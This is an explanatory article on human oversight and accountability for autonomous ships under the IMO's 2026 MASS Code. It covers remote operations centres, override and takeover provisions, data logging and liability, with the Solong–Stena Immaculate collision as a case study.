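# Human oversight of autonomous ships: accountability and the benefits of autonomy

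## Autonomous ships and the people who watch them

An autonomous ship, officially called a maritime autonomous surface ship (MASS), is a ship that can, to some degree, operate without human interaction. The definition comes from the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*, a voluntary safety standard that the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted in May 2026. It covers both a survey boat with nobody on board and a container ship with a full bridge team and a single function that runs without them. To qualify, a ship needs autonomous or remotely operated technology that supplements or replaces what people on board would otherwise do. Extra automation alone is not enough.

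Very few autonomous ships have no one on board. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), which announced the code, reports that the number of crewless or remotely operated ships is still limited, with more on trial. Kei (2026), who works at ABS, an American society that certifies ships, writes in *MASS Momentum* that attention has moved from fully unmanned ships to supervised and remotely supported ones. So most autonomous ships have people watching them, on board or ashore, who are expected to step in when something goes wrong and to answer for what the ship does.

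### The watch on an ordinary ship

The master commands a ship and is responsible for its safe operation. Because the master cannot be on the bridge around the clock, officers take turns on watch, commonly four hours at a time. Before departure the master has the route planned on charts, and the officer on watch verifies each course before the ship follows it. *STCW Chap VIII*, the watchkeeping chapter of the international standards for seafarers, sets out both duties. The Australian regulator AMSA publishes the same principles, under which the watch officer is "the master's representative" and is primarily responsible at all times for safe navigation. Anyone who later has to find out what happened can therefore identify both the master and the officer who was on watch at the time.

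A lookout usually stands watch with the officer. Rule 5 of the international collision regulations, *COLREG* (2026), requires every vessel to keep a proper lookout at all times "by sight and hearing" and by all other available means. At night, a second person with binoculars normally joins the officer on the bridge. The officer may keep the lookout alone in daylight and easy conditions.

An officer spends much of a watch on a small, recurring problem: whether another ship will hit theirs and, if so, which one should turn. Suppose a tanker appears three nautical miles away, off the starboard (right-hand) bow, on a crossing course. If its compass bearing stays the same while the distance shrinks, the two ships will collide. At a closing speed of 15 knots, they have twelve minutes. When two ships under engine power cross, the collision regulations require the one with the other on its starboard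 side to give way. The officer therefore turns to starboard, early and far enough for the tanker's crew to notice, and passes behind the tanker.

An autopilot holds a compass course or follows a line on the chart, and a basic one has no information about other traffic. It replaces the person at the wheel, but the officer's judgement is still needed. In fog, narrow channels or heavy traffic, a crew member steers by hand or watches the automatic steering continuously.

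### What the navigation system takes over

An autonomous navigation system can navigate the ship without human intervention under specified conditions. Its work has the same parts as the officer's. Under the code, a "control action" can be acquiring information, analysing it, making a decision or carrying the decision out, and software can do some of these while people do the others.

The first step is sensing. Radar gives the tanker's range and bearing, cameras show its shape and lights, and a radio receiver picks up the identity, position and speed that larger ships broadcast. The software has to merge these readings into one object. If it fails, the display may show two tankers, or none.

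Judging collision risk is mostly geometry. The software subtracts the ship's own velocity from another vessel's to get that vessel's motion relative to the ship, then projects the motion forward to find how close the two will come and when. If the distance is below a set limit, there is a risk of collision. Bridge radars have done this calculation for decades, but letting software act on the result is new.

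To choose a manoeuvre, a typical system tests possible changes of course and speed and rejects those that would break the collision regulations, take the ship out of safe water or bring it too close to another vessel. It then sends the chosen course and speed to the rudder and engines and checks that the ship responds.

Ships can become autonomous in stages. The IMO splits navigation into voyage planning, situational awareness, avoiding collisions and groundings, and following the route. Any of the four can be autonomous or remotely operated while people on board handle the others. Situational awareness, which means perceiving what is around the ship, understanding it and foreseeing what comes next, is probably the hardest to automate. A ship can follow a route by itself long before people trust it to keep its own lookout.

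The "specified conditions" matter as much as the software. Every autonomous ship is supposed to have an operational envelope, the conditions under which the whole ship can operate safely, such as a particular area, a maximum wave height, a certain density of traffic, and a working data connection. A ship that can no longer stay inside the envelope enters a fallback state that its designers defined in advance. One possible fallback is to stop and hold position, but that is not a good option in the middle of a busy channel.

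### Watching from shore

A remote operations centre is a place away from the ship from which people can operate some or all of its functions. The qualified person at the desk is called a remote operator. One of the best-known centres is at Horten, on the Oslofjord in Norway. It belongs to Massterly, which the technology supplier Kongsberg Maritime and the shipping group Wilhelmsen set up to run autonomous ships. According to Workboat365's *Massterly Reaches Three-Vessel Remote Supervision Milestone*, the Horten centre gives operators the same alarms, camera pictures and deck plans that the crew has on board, along with simplified displays.

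The simplified displays are meant to let one team watch several ships. *This technology makes it possible to be a seafarer—on land*, from SINTEF, the Norwegian research institute that helped develop the method, describes how this should work. In normal operation, the screens show only the most critical information about each ship. When one ship has a problem, the system alerts the crew ashore and the screens switch to a full view of that ship. If several ships have trouble at the same time, another team takes over some of them.

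The operator knows the ship only through a data link, by satellite or mobile network. An officer on the bridge can feel the ship roll and hear the engine change its note, but the operator gets only what the sensors pick up and the link can carry, after a delay. Links also fail for unexpected reasons. Kongsberg Maritime reports that Reach Remote 1, an uncrewed Norwegian survey vessel, occasionally lost connectivity because seagulls were nesting on its satellite antennas. A good ship is still unsafe if its link is unreliable. Kasimatis, in *What IMO’s MASS Code means for remote control and autonomy at sea*, written for the Norwegian certification society DNV, accordingly treats the ship, the centre, the link and the people at both ends as one system.

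### In the loop and on the loop

People ashore can play quite different roles in a ship's decisions. Under remote control, for example, the operator sees the tanker on the screens, decides to turn and sends the order. A person is steering the ship from a distance, even if it has advanced sensors.

With a human in the loop, in the strict sense, the navigation system works out the turn and proposes it, but the ship turns only if a person approves. With a human on the loop, the system makes the turn without waiting for approval, while a person watches and can intervene. The difference is clearest when the operator is away. Under remote control or with a human in the loop, the ship carries on towards the tanker unless a separate safeguard cuts in. With a human on the loop, the ship still turns, but nobody is there to stop it if the turn is wrong.

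Control can also pass from the system to a person midway. In a handover, the system detects a problem and passes control to a person. In a takeover, the person notices the problem and takes control without being asked. A takeover demands much more of the person, who must already be paying attention.

Common usage is looser than this. People usually call the whole subject "human in the loop", and often mean only that a person is supervising somewhere. For example, in *Operating Without People at Sea Doesn’t Mean Operating Without People*, Haagensen (2026), an executive at the marine survey company Ocean Infinity, defends keeping people "in the loop". But in the coastal surveillance work described in the same article, operators ashore monitor several vessels and intervene when required, which is strictly "on the loop". The difference matters when someone asks whether a person approved a particular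 turn or merely failed to stop it.

The main public reason for keeping a person involved is accountability: an identifiable person or body can be made to explain and answer for what the ship did. A navigation system cannot lose its licence or give evidence in court. Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm or bear a penalty, is separate and can fall on a company whose staff did nothing wrong. But a person who can intervene is expensive, because staffing one desk day and night takes more than four people on 40-hour weeks, before holidays and sickness. If the ship has to wait for approval, it loses some of its twelve minutes. The camera pictures a person needs to judge the situation also use bandwidth, which is costly and sometimes scarce far from land. An operator who has just looked up from another ship can also mistakenly cancel a turn that the software had right. Oversight is worth having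 when the accountability it provides and the mistakes it catches outweigh these drawbacks, and that balance will differ between a survey boat in open water and a loaded ship approaching a harbour.

### What is in service in late 2026

Small vessels are ahead of large ships in autonomy. An uncrewed surface vessel (USV) is a vessel, usually small, with nobody on board, that people steer remotely or that runs on its own software. One reason USVs are ahead, according to Reiner (2026) in *Autonomy Offshore*, is that they usually work within one country's waters under that country's rules, while large ships trading internationally are waiting for a binding code that is not due until 2032. USVs are also well suited to surveying a seabed or a pipeline, which means following planned lines for days and bringing back comparable data.

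Reach Remote 1 is a 24-metre vessel that inspects pipelines. During 2025 its operator, Reach Subsea, won permission to sail it without an assisting vessel, after the Norwegian authorities had demanded extensive reports and risk assessments. In February 2026 Reach Subsea (2026) announced that full Norwegian approval for commercial work in European waters had replaced a temporary permission, and that it had won a contract to inspect much of the subsea network of the gas pipeline company Gassco. Britain then accepted the Norwegian certificate for inspection work in its own waters, according to the Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *UK–Norway collaboration enables vital offshore energy operations* (2026).

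The British agency calls Reach Remote 1 "fully autonomous", which is probably an overstatement. Nobody is on board, but a shore crew seems to be watching it closely. SINTEF presents the vessel as an example of remote operation and quotes a Kongsberg Maritime manager who says the crew's current view is similar to the full single-ship view that a fleet operator would get only when something goes wrong.

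Coastal cargo ships are at an earlier stage. The best known is Yara Birkeland, an electric container ship that carries fertiliser for the Norwegian company Yara from its factory at Herøya to the port of Brevik, 11 nautical miles and about an hour away. It holds 120 standard containers and has been in commercial service since spring 2022. It made its first fully autonomous voyage, under human supervision, in March 2023. In a progress report after two years of service, Yara said that the ship left the quay, crossed and docked automatically while a navigator on board watched. Crew members still moored it by hand. Tests of the system meant to recognise and navigate around other ships and obstacles had not started. The two-year trial, which was meant to end in certification by late 2024, was running late and was expected to finish around early 2026.

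Since then, engineering work has moved ashore. Massterly operates Yara Birkeland together with Marit and Therese, two electric cargo vessels that cross the Oslofjord for the grocery group ASKO. All three began with five or six people on board. The trade magazine Skipsrevyen later reported a crew of three, the third being the engineer, and hopes of reducing it to two. Under the plan Kongsberg described, the chief engineer can monitor and control the power system, ballast water and deck machinery from a desk at Horten. According to Workboat365, approval came in July 2025 for one ship and in October 2025 for two, and a trial of "three-vessel remote supervision" began in February 2026. During that trial, the operator coordinated with bridge teams who were still on board, rather than navigating the three ships from shore.

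By mid-2026 all three ships were sailing without a chief engineer, according to SINTEF, and Marit carried two people pending final approval. The next step is permission to move the navigator ashore, and after that the captain. So the world's best-known autonomous ship has people on board who can take control, including its captain.

The third group consists of conventional, fully crewed ships with added navigation software. The Maritime Executive's *Polaris Evaluates "Unmanned Bridge" for Open-Ocean Navigation* notes that most of these systems only assist the bridge team. The software points out another ship and may suggest a turn, but the officer decides. Polaris Shipping, a South Korean owner of very large ore carriers, is evaluating whether the bridge could be left empty in the open ocean, though the ordinary watch continues for now. The general idea is that in clear weather, far from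 land and with all equipment working, the officer could leave the bridge and the system would call when it needed someone. Engine rooms on many ships have run this way at night for decades, with an alarm in the duty engineer's cabin. On the bridge, safety would depend entirely on the software calling the officer when needed, since an officer asleep in a cabin cannot notice a ship that the software has missed.

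## What the 2026 international code asks of the human in charge

The MASS Code, which took effect on 1 July 2026, is the first worldwide framework for autonomous ships. It puts a human master in charge of each one.

### Scope and status

The code applies to cargo ships that come under chapter I of SOLAS, the main international convention on ship safety, and to the remote operations centres that serve them. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code for the Safety of Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (2026) gives the threshold as 500 gross tonnage, a measure of a ship's internal volume. The code excludes passenger ships, high-speed cargo craft, warships and government ships on non-commercial service. It applies to a cargo ship only where the flag state, the country that registers the ship, judges that compliance with the existing rules would be impracticable or insufficient.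 The collision regulations apply in any case.

These limits exclude the best-known autonomous vessels. Reach Remote 1 is far too small. Yara Birkeland is excluded because it sails between two Norwegian ports, and chapter I of SOLAS generally covers only international voyages. Governments can still apply the code to such ships, and the resolution that adopted it invites them to do so, as far as practicable, for vessels under 500 gross tonnage.

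The code is voluntary, so its provisions use "should" almost throughout and bind an owner only if the flag state makes them a condition of approval. The owner first writes a "concept of operations", which describes what the ship does, where it sails, and which person or software performs and supervises each function. The flag state then judges the design, the risk assessment and the test results against that document, aiming for the level of safety it would expect of a conventional ship. A ship that passes receives a MASS Safety Certificate. Its remote operations centre needs a separate certificate for each ship it operates.

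The code covers human oversight, command and data logging in part II, whose principles apply to every ship that seeks certification. The detailed goals for navigation, including the override, are in part III, but the flag state can agree to waive chapters of that part if the ship's design makes them unnecessary.

### Understand, supervise, override

Under paragraph 8.7.1, the crew members and remote operators who manage the ship should be able to understand what the system reports, supervise it and verify its decisions "as appropriate", and intervene or override it if required.

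With the tanker twelve minutes from a collision, an operator ashore has the abilities in this paragraph of the code if the screen shows that the system has detected the tanker and plans to turn to starboard, and if the operator can stop the turn. Nobody has to approve the turn first. The words "as appropriate" let the owner and the flag state decide how much checking is needed, so the code permits a human on the loop without requiring a human in the loop.

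To use these abilities, the person should have "ample time and sufficient information" to gain situational awareness, assume responsibility and exercise control (paragraph 8.7.4). Under paragraph 10.7, the software should supply accurate, timely and unambiguous information, indicate the status of each task so that a person can verify the system's behaviour at any time, and allow a takeover within a time frame that minimises risk and disruption. A display showing the tanker's predicted closest approach and the software's chosen turn would be much more likely to meet these provisions than one showing only a green light, which would presumably fail.

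Under paragraph 16.5, a person should be able to override the navigation system from any place that can control navigation. The override controls should be simple, work independently of the systems they control, and take effect immediately. They need to be independent because a frozen navigation computer may not respond to an order to hand over control. An override from shore still depends on the data link. Under the code, the link should therefore keep its capacity after any single failure, and the ship should enter a fallback state when necessary if the connection degrades.

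"Immediately" describes how quickly the equipment can transfer control. That can happen within a second, but an operator who has just looked up from another screen may need far longer to work out why the ship is turning. Paragraph 8.7.4 is meant to address this delay, but it doesn't specify a length of time.

Friedman (2026), in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, doubts that a completely autonomous function can exist in practice under the code, because the code defines "autonomous" equipment as able to determine its actions without human intervention under specified conditions, yet also requires human oversight. Friedman teaches international relations at the University of Haifa and worked from the draft text. The contradiction is probably less serious than Friedman suggests, because a function can run by itself with a human on the loop. But the doubt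 holds for whole ships, because the code has no category for a ship that nobody supervises.

### Always prepared to take over

Paragraph 8.7.2 is the most demanding of the oversight rules. Its premise is that operating a ship without any human interaction has limitations, so the people managing the ship should "always be able and prepared to take over" its autonomous functions "without risk to the outcome of the task".

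Nobody can meet the last condition literally, because every change of control carries some risk, including the change of watch on an ordinary bridge. Paragraph 10.7 calls only for a time frame that minimises risk, and a flag state will probably have to read 8.7.2 the same way.

"Always prepared" is harder to interpret loosely. Suppose a navigation system needs help only once in every 500 hours of watching. An operator who works 40 hours a week would meet a problem about every twelve weeks, but would have to be equally ready throughout. Psychologists have known since the 1940s that people watching for rare signals begin to miss them, often within the first half-hour, and improving the navigation system makes the signals even rarer.

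Whether an operator can comply depends largely on who notices the problem. In a handover, the software raises an alarm, and the operator has to be awake, qualified and at or near the desk, with enough time left to act. A company can organise this and an inspector can check most of it. In a takeover, there is no alarm. The software has missed the tanker or merged it with another ship, and someone two hours into a quiet watch has to notice unprompted, with perhaps twelve minutes left to act. A person watching passively is unlikely to do this reliably. An operator can therefore probably meet 8.7.2 for problems the software detects, but probably cannot keep doing so for hours for the problems it misses, where a human check is most useful.

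The code does contain some help for the human in charge. Under paragraph 14.3, companies should design watchkeeping duties to maintain "operational attentiveness", and staffing levels should allow for fatigue and rest. Under an annex, the owner should set out the division of tasks so that the flag state can evaluate the operators' expected workload. Remote operators should also take part in testing the system in realistic scenarios before it is certified.

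None of this tests whether operators stay alert. Ordinary ships carry an alarm that the watch officer has to reset every few minutes, and a remote operations centre could install one too, but resetting it shows only that somebody is awake. A better test would introduce an unannounced fault in the third hour of a quiet simulated watch and record whether and when the operator noticed. The code's list of matters for the test plan includes unexpected inputs, system failures and fallback states, but no trial of this kind. A flag state could ask for one, since it may request information beyond the code's list.

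Saudi Arabia proposed including human-automation interaction in the code, but according to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session*, the committee preferred to consider the matter later, during a trial period known as the experience-building phase. For now, 8.7.2 makes it easy to name someone as accountable for a collision, but that person may not have been able to prevent it. An investigator can point to an operator who was not prepared to take over, even if hardly anyone would have been after three uneventful hours.

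### One master at a time

Under paragraph 8.7.3, every autonomous ship has a human master who is responsible for it in every mode of operation and has the means to intervene. Paragraph 14.2.1 allows the master to be on board or in a remote operations centre. It also allows several masters to take turns during one voyage, but only one should be responsible at any time.

A company could therefore run one centre in Europe and another in Asia and pass command between them, so that nobody has to work at night. Before accepting command, the incoming master should have enough time, resources and procedures to gain situational awareness and become fully familiar with the ship and the centre. Under separate rules for the controls, two places should never be able to exercise control at the same time, and both the ship and the centre should clearly indicate which place has it. These rules are the strongest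 part of the code for accountability because, if a company follows them, an investigator can identify the one person who was in command at any given time.

The rule that the master should be on board if there are other "crew or persons on board" has larger practical effects. On an international ship, the captain could move ashore only when everybody else had left, so an owner could not keep two technicians on board and command the ship from a desk. The largest saving in crew would therefore come all at once, when the ship sails with nobody on board. The code does not strictly cover Massterly's three ships, whose captains are eventually meant to move ashore, because the ships sail domestically.

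Read literally, the rule also covers people whom an uncrewed ship has rescued from the water. The drafters almost certainly did not intend this, because the chapter on search and rescue provides for rescued people to communicate with the remote operations centre.

The code limits the number of masters per ship but not the number of ships per master, so one person ashore could command several ships at once. A master ashore still has to sleep, and on an ordinary ship the watch officer represents the master during that time. According to IMO, the committee discussed whether the code needed separate provisions on delegating the master's tasks and decided that it did not "at this stage". Remote operators may keep the watch from shore or share it with people on board, provided that the lines of authority are clear and the operators' qualifications at least meet the international standards for seafarers.

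Those same standards require a watch officer to be physically present on the bridge or in a directly associated place, such as the chartroom. The code allows a flag state to treat a remote operations centre as such a place. During the negotiations, one delegation objected that nobody yet had enough experience with these centres to decide the question. The objection is fair, because a centre may be a thousand miles from the bridge windows that an officer in the chartroom can reach in a few steps.

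The code requires the master's advance approval for one navigational decision, the voyage plan. Under paragraph 16.4.1, the navigation system should not be able to use a voyage plan, or any modification of it, until the master has verified and approved it. If the software wrote the plan, it should present it in a form that the master can approve. This is a human in the loop in the strict sense, and the timing is sensible because a master usually has hours to study a route before departure.

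The turn to avoid the tanker comes under a separate paragraph, 16.4.3, which has no approval step. But the system should keep within preset limits of deviation from the route and alert the master when conditions require it to depart from the plan. If avoiding the tanker takes the ship outside those limits, the turn could count as a collision manoeuvre, which the system may make alone, or as a modified plan, which the master has to approve. The code does not specify which applies. An owner would be wise to decide this in the concept of operations, because waiting for approval could use up most of the twelve minutes.

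### The evidence trail

Investigators need records to hold anyone to account after an accident. Under paragraph 9.10 of the text that IMO adopted, logs should be detailed enough to restore a complete record of the ship's operations, including remote operation and automated decision-making. Owners should keep the data for at least 30 days and give it to the flag state and accident investigators on request. There should be a way to protect the data on board during an accident and retrieve it afterwards. The SOLAS rules on voyage data recorders, the "black boxes" of shipping, apply to all autonomous ships. The remote operations centre should also keep its own data in tamper-proof storage.

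Suppose the ship turned towards the tanker. An investigator would want the radar and camera readings, the object the software identified from them, the predicted closest approach, and the manoeuvres the software chose and rejected. The investigator would also need the software version and a record of what the operator's screen displayed at each moment. The code asks for "appropriate detail" without listing these items, so the owner and the flag state have to define it. From a log of rudder orders alone, an investigator could tell that the ship turned, but not why, or whether the operator could have noticed in time.

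Thirty days matches the long-term memory of an ordinary voyage data recorder. That is long enough to investigate a collision, which somebody usually reports at once, but short for problems that build up slowly. If operators had been dismissing alarms for six months, or the software had steered too close to fishing boats every week, most of the evidence would be gone before anyone asked for it. A flag state that wants to learn from near misses should require a longer period.

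Paragraph 10.5 extends accountability to the companies that develop, deploy or operate the software. They should have mechanisms to ensure accountability, and an auditor should be able to trace the software back to them. This partly corrects the imbalance that 8.7.2 creates. If the software failed to detect the tanker, the software's maker has to explain the failure, not only the operator. But the paragraph refers to "entities" rather than people, and it attaches no penalty to a poor explanation. The code also has no rule on liability, so national law and other conventions decide who pays.

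### What the code leaves to flag states

The code sets no maximum number of ships per operator. The closest provision is paragraph 6.4.2, under which, if a flag state has approved a centre's operators to control one ship and the company adds a second, it "may be necessary" to review the assumptions behind the approval. A workstation that shows alerts from several ships should sort them by ship and be able to pass one ship's alerts to another desk.

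The rules on staffing are a little firmer. A centre with several ships needs a minimum staffing document for each ship and a master plan for watchkeeping across all of them. Every flag state that issued one of the documents has to approve the plan. A centre with ships flagged in three countries would need three approvals, so its plan would have to satisfy the most cautious of the three governments.

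The code does not set a takeover time in seconds either, and uses only phrases such as "ample time" and "sufficient time". For the tanker, one flag state might accept a system that calls the operator ten minutes before the collision, while another might accept four.

*From MASS Code to Maritime Practice*, which Liam Talbot wrote for IMarEST, a professional institute of marine engineers and scientists, gives a good reason for leaving the numbers out. It argues that the vessels differ too much, and the technology changes too quickly, for rules built around particular technical solutions. A takeover time that suits a survey boat in open water could be useless for a tug in a harbour. But Talbot also points out that much work remains before an engineer can prove that a system meets a requirement in the code. Somebody has to decide which conditions mark the limits of safe operation, how the ship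 detects that it is approaching them, and what evidence shows that its fallback is safe. Talbot warns that standards could fragment if every operator, supplier and regulator decides these things separately.

So far, flag states have done more to test autonomous ships than to set numerical values for the code's requirements. The U.S. Coast Guard's August 2026 notice explains the code and its timetable but announces no American procedure for certifying ships under it. Japan has told the committee about trials with four vessels and two remote operations centres, and Russia has reported on autonomous ships under its own flag. Britain's acceptance of the Norwegian certificate for Reach Remote 1 shows that two governments can agree on one vessel without shared numerical values, but each new pair of countries would have to reach its own agreement.

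The big open registries will matter more for ocean shipping. Liberia and the Marshall Islands together register a large share of the world's cargo fleet, so their reading of "ample time" could become the usual one. Both helped to write the code. A Marshall Islands delegate chaired the group that drafted it between sessions, and LISCR, the company that runs Liberia's registry, took part in the working group in May, according to its *MSC 111 Meeting Summary*.

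Port inspectors will also need to know which documents to ask for. ABS (2026) reports that work at the IMO in July 2026 produced an updated list of the documents ships must carry, which includes the MASS Safety Certificate. Several IMO committees still need to approve the list.

### The road to a binding code

Under IMO's revised road map, governments will collect and analyse data on how the voluntary code works in practice during an experience-building phase. Work is to start in 2028 on drafting the mandatory code and a new SOLAS chapter, XVI, that would make it binding. IMO expects to adopt both by 1 July 2030, for entry into force on 1 January 2032. The road map also includes a check on whether the mandatory text is mature enough, which could move the final date.

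As of early December 2026, the experience-building phase still has no framework. The working group at the May session was to draft one if time permitted, but it did not. The task passed to the committee's next session, which starts on 14 December, according to IMO's *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee (14 to 18 December 2026)* (2026). The draft instructions for that session also call for a reporting template, specifications for a shared data repository, and detailed requests to the other IMO bodies that will review the code.

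Earlier timetables have slipped. *Slow Steaming to a Mandatory International MASS Code* (Cain and Orford, 2022) reported a plan for a voluntary code in the second half of 2024 and a mandatory one in force on 1 January 2028. Marine Link published a later version that moved the voluntary code to May 2025 and the mandatory one to July 2030. The voluntary code arrived a year late, but the 2030 date did not change, so governments have lost a year for gathering evidence. At the May session, several delegations called the timetable unrealistic and suggested 2036 for entry into force. The working group acknowledged that 2032 was ambitious but kept that date.

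The reporting template may matter more than the date. With so few autonomous ships at sea, even several years of accident reports would provide little evidence of how long a takeover takes or how many ships one operator can handle. If the template also covers near misses, the time from alarm to action, and the number of ships the operator was supervising, the drafters of the binding code will have data for setting numbers. With accident reports alone, the phrase "ample time" will probably still be in use in 2032.

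## Who answers when an autonomous ship causes harm

Under the MASS Code, other law determines who pays for a collision and who can go to prison. In *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control*, Leite Neves da Luz distinguishes three easily confused concepts: the master's operational responsibility for the ship, the duty of the companies behind the software to account for what it did, and legal liability.

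The three do not always occur together. An owner can owe millions for the mistake of an employee it had good reason to trust, and a perfect log of a collision may show that nobody was careless. The 2025 collision between the container ship Solong and the tanker Stena Immaculate is a good first case because English courts have ruled on the master's guilt and the owners' financial liability.

### The watch on the Solong

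On the morning of 10 March 2025, the Solong, bound from Grangemouth in Scotland to Rotterdam, ran into the side of the tanker Stena Immaculate at about 16 knots. The tanker was anchored off the Humber with more than 220,000 barrels of jet fuel on board. The collision and fire killed Mark Pernia, a seaman working at the Solong's bow. The tanker had been dead ahead and within range of the Solong's radar for more than half an hour.

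The master, Vladimir Motin, was alone on the bridge. Pernia was on standby as a lookout, but Motin never called him. British accident investigators' interim findings put visibility in the area at between 0.25 and 2 nautical miles, according to The Maritime Executive's *UK Reports Says Neither Ship Had Lookouts Despite Patchy Visibility*.

Motin told the jury that he had noticed the tanker eight miles away, planned to turn about one mile from it, and then pressed the wrong button when he tried to switch from autopilot to manual steering. In *R v Vladimir Motin*, the judge, Baker (2026), did not believe him. Baker thought it more likely that Motin had stopped keeping a proper lookout about ten minutes before the tanker came within radar range, while the chief engineer and the cook were visiting the bridge, and that he noticed the tanker only at or just before impact. Sounding the general alarm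 would have saved Pernia.

The jury convicted Motin of gross negligence manslaughter, and on 5 February 2026 he received six years in prison. The prosecution had asked for a higher category of culpability, "blatant disregard for a very high risk of death". Baker decided the case fell just short of that category, because a master who has not seen the danger is less culpable than one who sees it and continues anyway. Motin had also routinely sailed without the alarm that checks whether the watch officer is awake. Baker called this a knowing breach of the SOLAS convention, but did not find that the alarm would have prevented the collision.

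A qualified person on the bridge, with working controls and plenty of time, did nothing to stop the ship. Motin's presence made it easy to hold someone to account, but Baker still had to infer what Motin had seen from indirect evidence, including his inaction for a minute after the impact, what he told the chief engineer, and messages from his wife.

### What the shipowner pays

Suppose the Solong had been an autonomous ship with nobody on board. The software fails to recognise the anchored tanker, the remote operator doesn't notice it either, and the collision injures people on the tanker. One company owns the ship, a contractor runs the remote operations centre, and a third company wrote the navigation software.

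The tanker's owner would probably sue the shipowner first. In most seafaring countries, though not the United States, the Collision Convention of 1910 governs such claims. The side at fault pays for the damage, and if both sides are at fault, they share it in proportion to their fault. If the collision was an accident, or its cause remains in doubt, each side bears its own loss. The convention also abolished legal presumptions of fault, so the claimant has to prove fault.

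Fault is often simple to establish on a crewed ship. The Solong's owners, for example, conceded a gross failure of watchkeeping. Software makes it harder, because the convention refers to the fault of a "vessel" and its drafters assumed that a person had been careless. If software fails to keep a proper lookout, a court could treat that failure as the ship's fault without looking further, or it could insist on finding a careless person, such as a manager who skimped on testing. Under the second reading, the owner of an anchored tanker rammed by an autonomous ship would have to bear the loss if everyone had taken reasonable care. A court would probably try hard to avoid that result, but the question is open.

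The shipowner can also cap what it pays. Under a 1976 convention on limitation of liability, the cap depends on the ship's tonnage, not on the damage. The current limit for property claims is 1.51 million special drawing rights, a unit based on a basket of currencies, for a ship of up to 2,000 gross tonnage, plus 604 for each further ton up to 30,000. A separate limit for death and injury is twice as high. For a ship of about 7,850 gross tonnage, the Solong's size, the two limits add up to some 15 million units. The Maritime Executive's *UK Permits Liabilities Limitation in Solong-Stena Immaculate 2025 Allision* gives a consistent figure of around $20 million for all claimants together. An uncrewed ship built without crew quarters would have a slightly lower tonnage and therefore a slightly lower cap.

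Breaking the cap is extremely hard. The claimant must prove that the loss resulted from the owner's personal act or omission, committed either with intent to cause such loss or recklessly and knowing that it would probably result. In May 2026 the judge from the criminal trial struck out the tanker side's attempt to break the cap before it went to trial, citing a 2021 IMO resolution under which the right to limit is "virtually unbreakable" (Baker, 2026, *MS "Solong" Schiffahrtsgesellschaft mbH & Co KG v Samskip Multimodal BV*). Even if a master rams another ship on purpose, the owner's cap remains intact unless the master is also an owner. Counsel found only one English case in which a claimant had broken the cap under this convention, and the owner in that case had arranged for the ship to be sunk.

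The tanker side argued that managers ashore must have known how Motin ran the ship, and pointed to the "designated person ashore", the safety contact every shipping company must appoint. Baker held that this person links the ship to the decision-makers but is not automatically one of them. The supervisor of a remote operations centre would probably be in the same position.

Remote operation could still give claimants more evidence. Motin's habits were out of sight at sea, and Baker saw no basis even to allege that the directors knew of them. In a remote operations centre, missed alarms and disabled safeguards would appear in the company's own logs and perhaps in its monthly reports. Baker accepted that an owner's decision to keep employing a master known to navigate dangerously could, in principle, remove the cap on the owner's liability. A director's decision to keep software in service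 after reading that it misses anchored ships looks similar, though the claimant would still have to prove that the director realised a collision was probable.

Small companies that run uncrewed vessels are more likely to lose the cap on their liability, because a director may sometimes control a vessel remotely. In a case that Baker discussed, the co-owner of a fishing boat had personally steered it the wrong way along a traffic lane in the Dover Strait, and the court refused to uphold the cap without a trial. But a claimant who breaks the cap may gain little, because the owner's insurance stops paying at about the same level of fault.

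### The master and the operator ashore

On the Solong, one man was both master and watch officer. When a ship is controlled from shore, the master may be asleep while a remote operator keeps the watch. The operator would then answer for how they kept it, and the master mainly for the standing orders and how the watch was organised. Suing either of them for the damage would recover little money. The 1976 convention also extends the owner's liability cap to people for whose acts the owner is responsible.

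Criminal law is a more serious threat to operators. To convict someone of gross negligence manslaughter, an English jury must be sure that the defendant breached a duty of care, that the breach created a serious and obvious risk of death and caused a death, and that it was bad enough to be criminal. After Motin's conviction, a Crown Prosecution Service prosecutor described "truly, exceptionally bad negligence". Missing a warning sign after three uneventful hours, as most people would, should not meet that standard.

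The code allows a master to command from shore only when nobody is on board, so moving the master ashore changes who is at risk. If the Solong had been commanded from shore, Mark Pernia would not have been at the bow, and only people on other vessels could have been harmed.

The evidence would be better too. In *Accountability in an autonomous era* (Andrews, 2024), Neil Salter, who chairs IMarEST's group on autonomous ships, says that people involved in an accident are asked what information was available and what they did with it. A good log from a remote operations centre could record both. If the tanker never appeared on the display, the operator has a strong defence that Motin did not have. If an alarm sounded and the operator clicked it away, the log is proof of the warning, and by Baker's reasoning ignoring a known danger is worse than failing to notice one.

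Bringing the accused to court could be harder when a ship is controlled remotely. Motin, a Russian commanding a Portuguese-flagged ship, came ashore in England after the collision, and the police could interview him there. A master working from another country might have to be extradited. For collisions on the high seas, article 97 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS) allows only the flag state and the accused's own country to prosecute the master or anyone else "in the service of the ship". Read literally, the article could prevent the country that hosts the centre from prosecuting a foreign operator who works there. It is also unclear whether a contractor's employee is in the service of the ship.

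After an ordinary lapse, prosecutors are more likely to charge a lesser offence. Under British law, a breach of the collision regulations is an offence by the owner, the master and anyone responsible for the vessel's conduct at the time, unless they took all reasonable precautions. That wording easily covers a remote operator. Prosecutors already charge people ashore. After the container ship Dali destroyed a bridge in Baltimore, the American authorities indicted the company that managed the ship and its technical superintendent, according to The Maritime Executive.

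### The remote centre and the software maker

The contractor that runs the centre could be liable for its own negligence, for example by putting one operator in charge of too many ships or by continuing to use a data link it knew to be unreliable. It would try to claim the shipowner's cap on liability, which also covers a ship's manager and operator. Its argument is good if it navigates the ship, but much weaker if it only rents out desks and screens. If several centres take turns during a voyage, the claimant also has to establish which of them had control. Ross Macfarlane, also quoted by Andrews, suggests borrowing the "accountable manager" from aviation, one named person who answers to the regulator wherever in the world the incident happens.

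The software maker is not on the convention's list of those who can limit their liability, so its liability is probably uncapped. That gives claimants a reason to sue it once the owner's $20 million has run out. Salter expects that insurers might also try to recover their payments from the writers of the algorithms. The tanker's owner has no contract with the maker, so it would normally have to prove negligence, which means finding out how the maker trained and tested the software.

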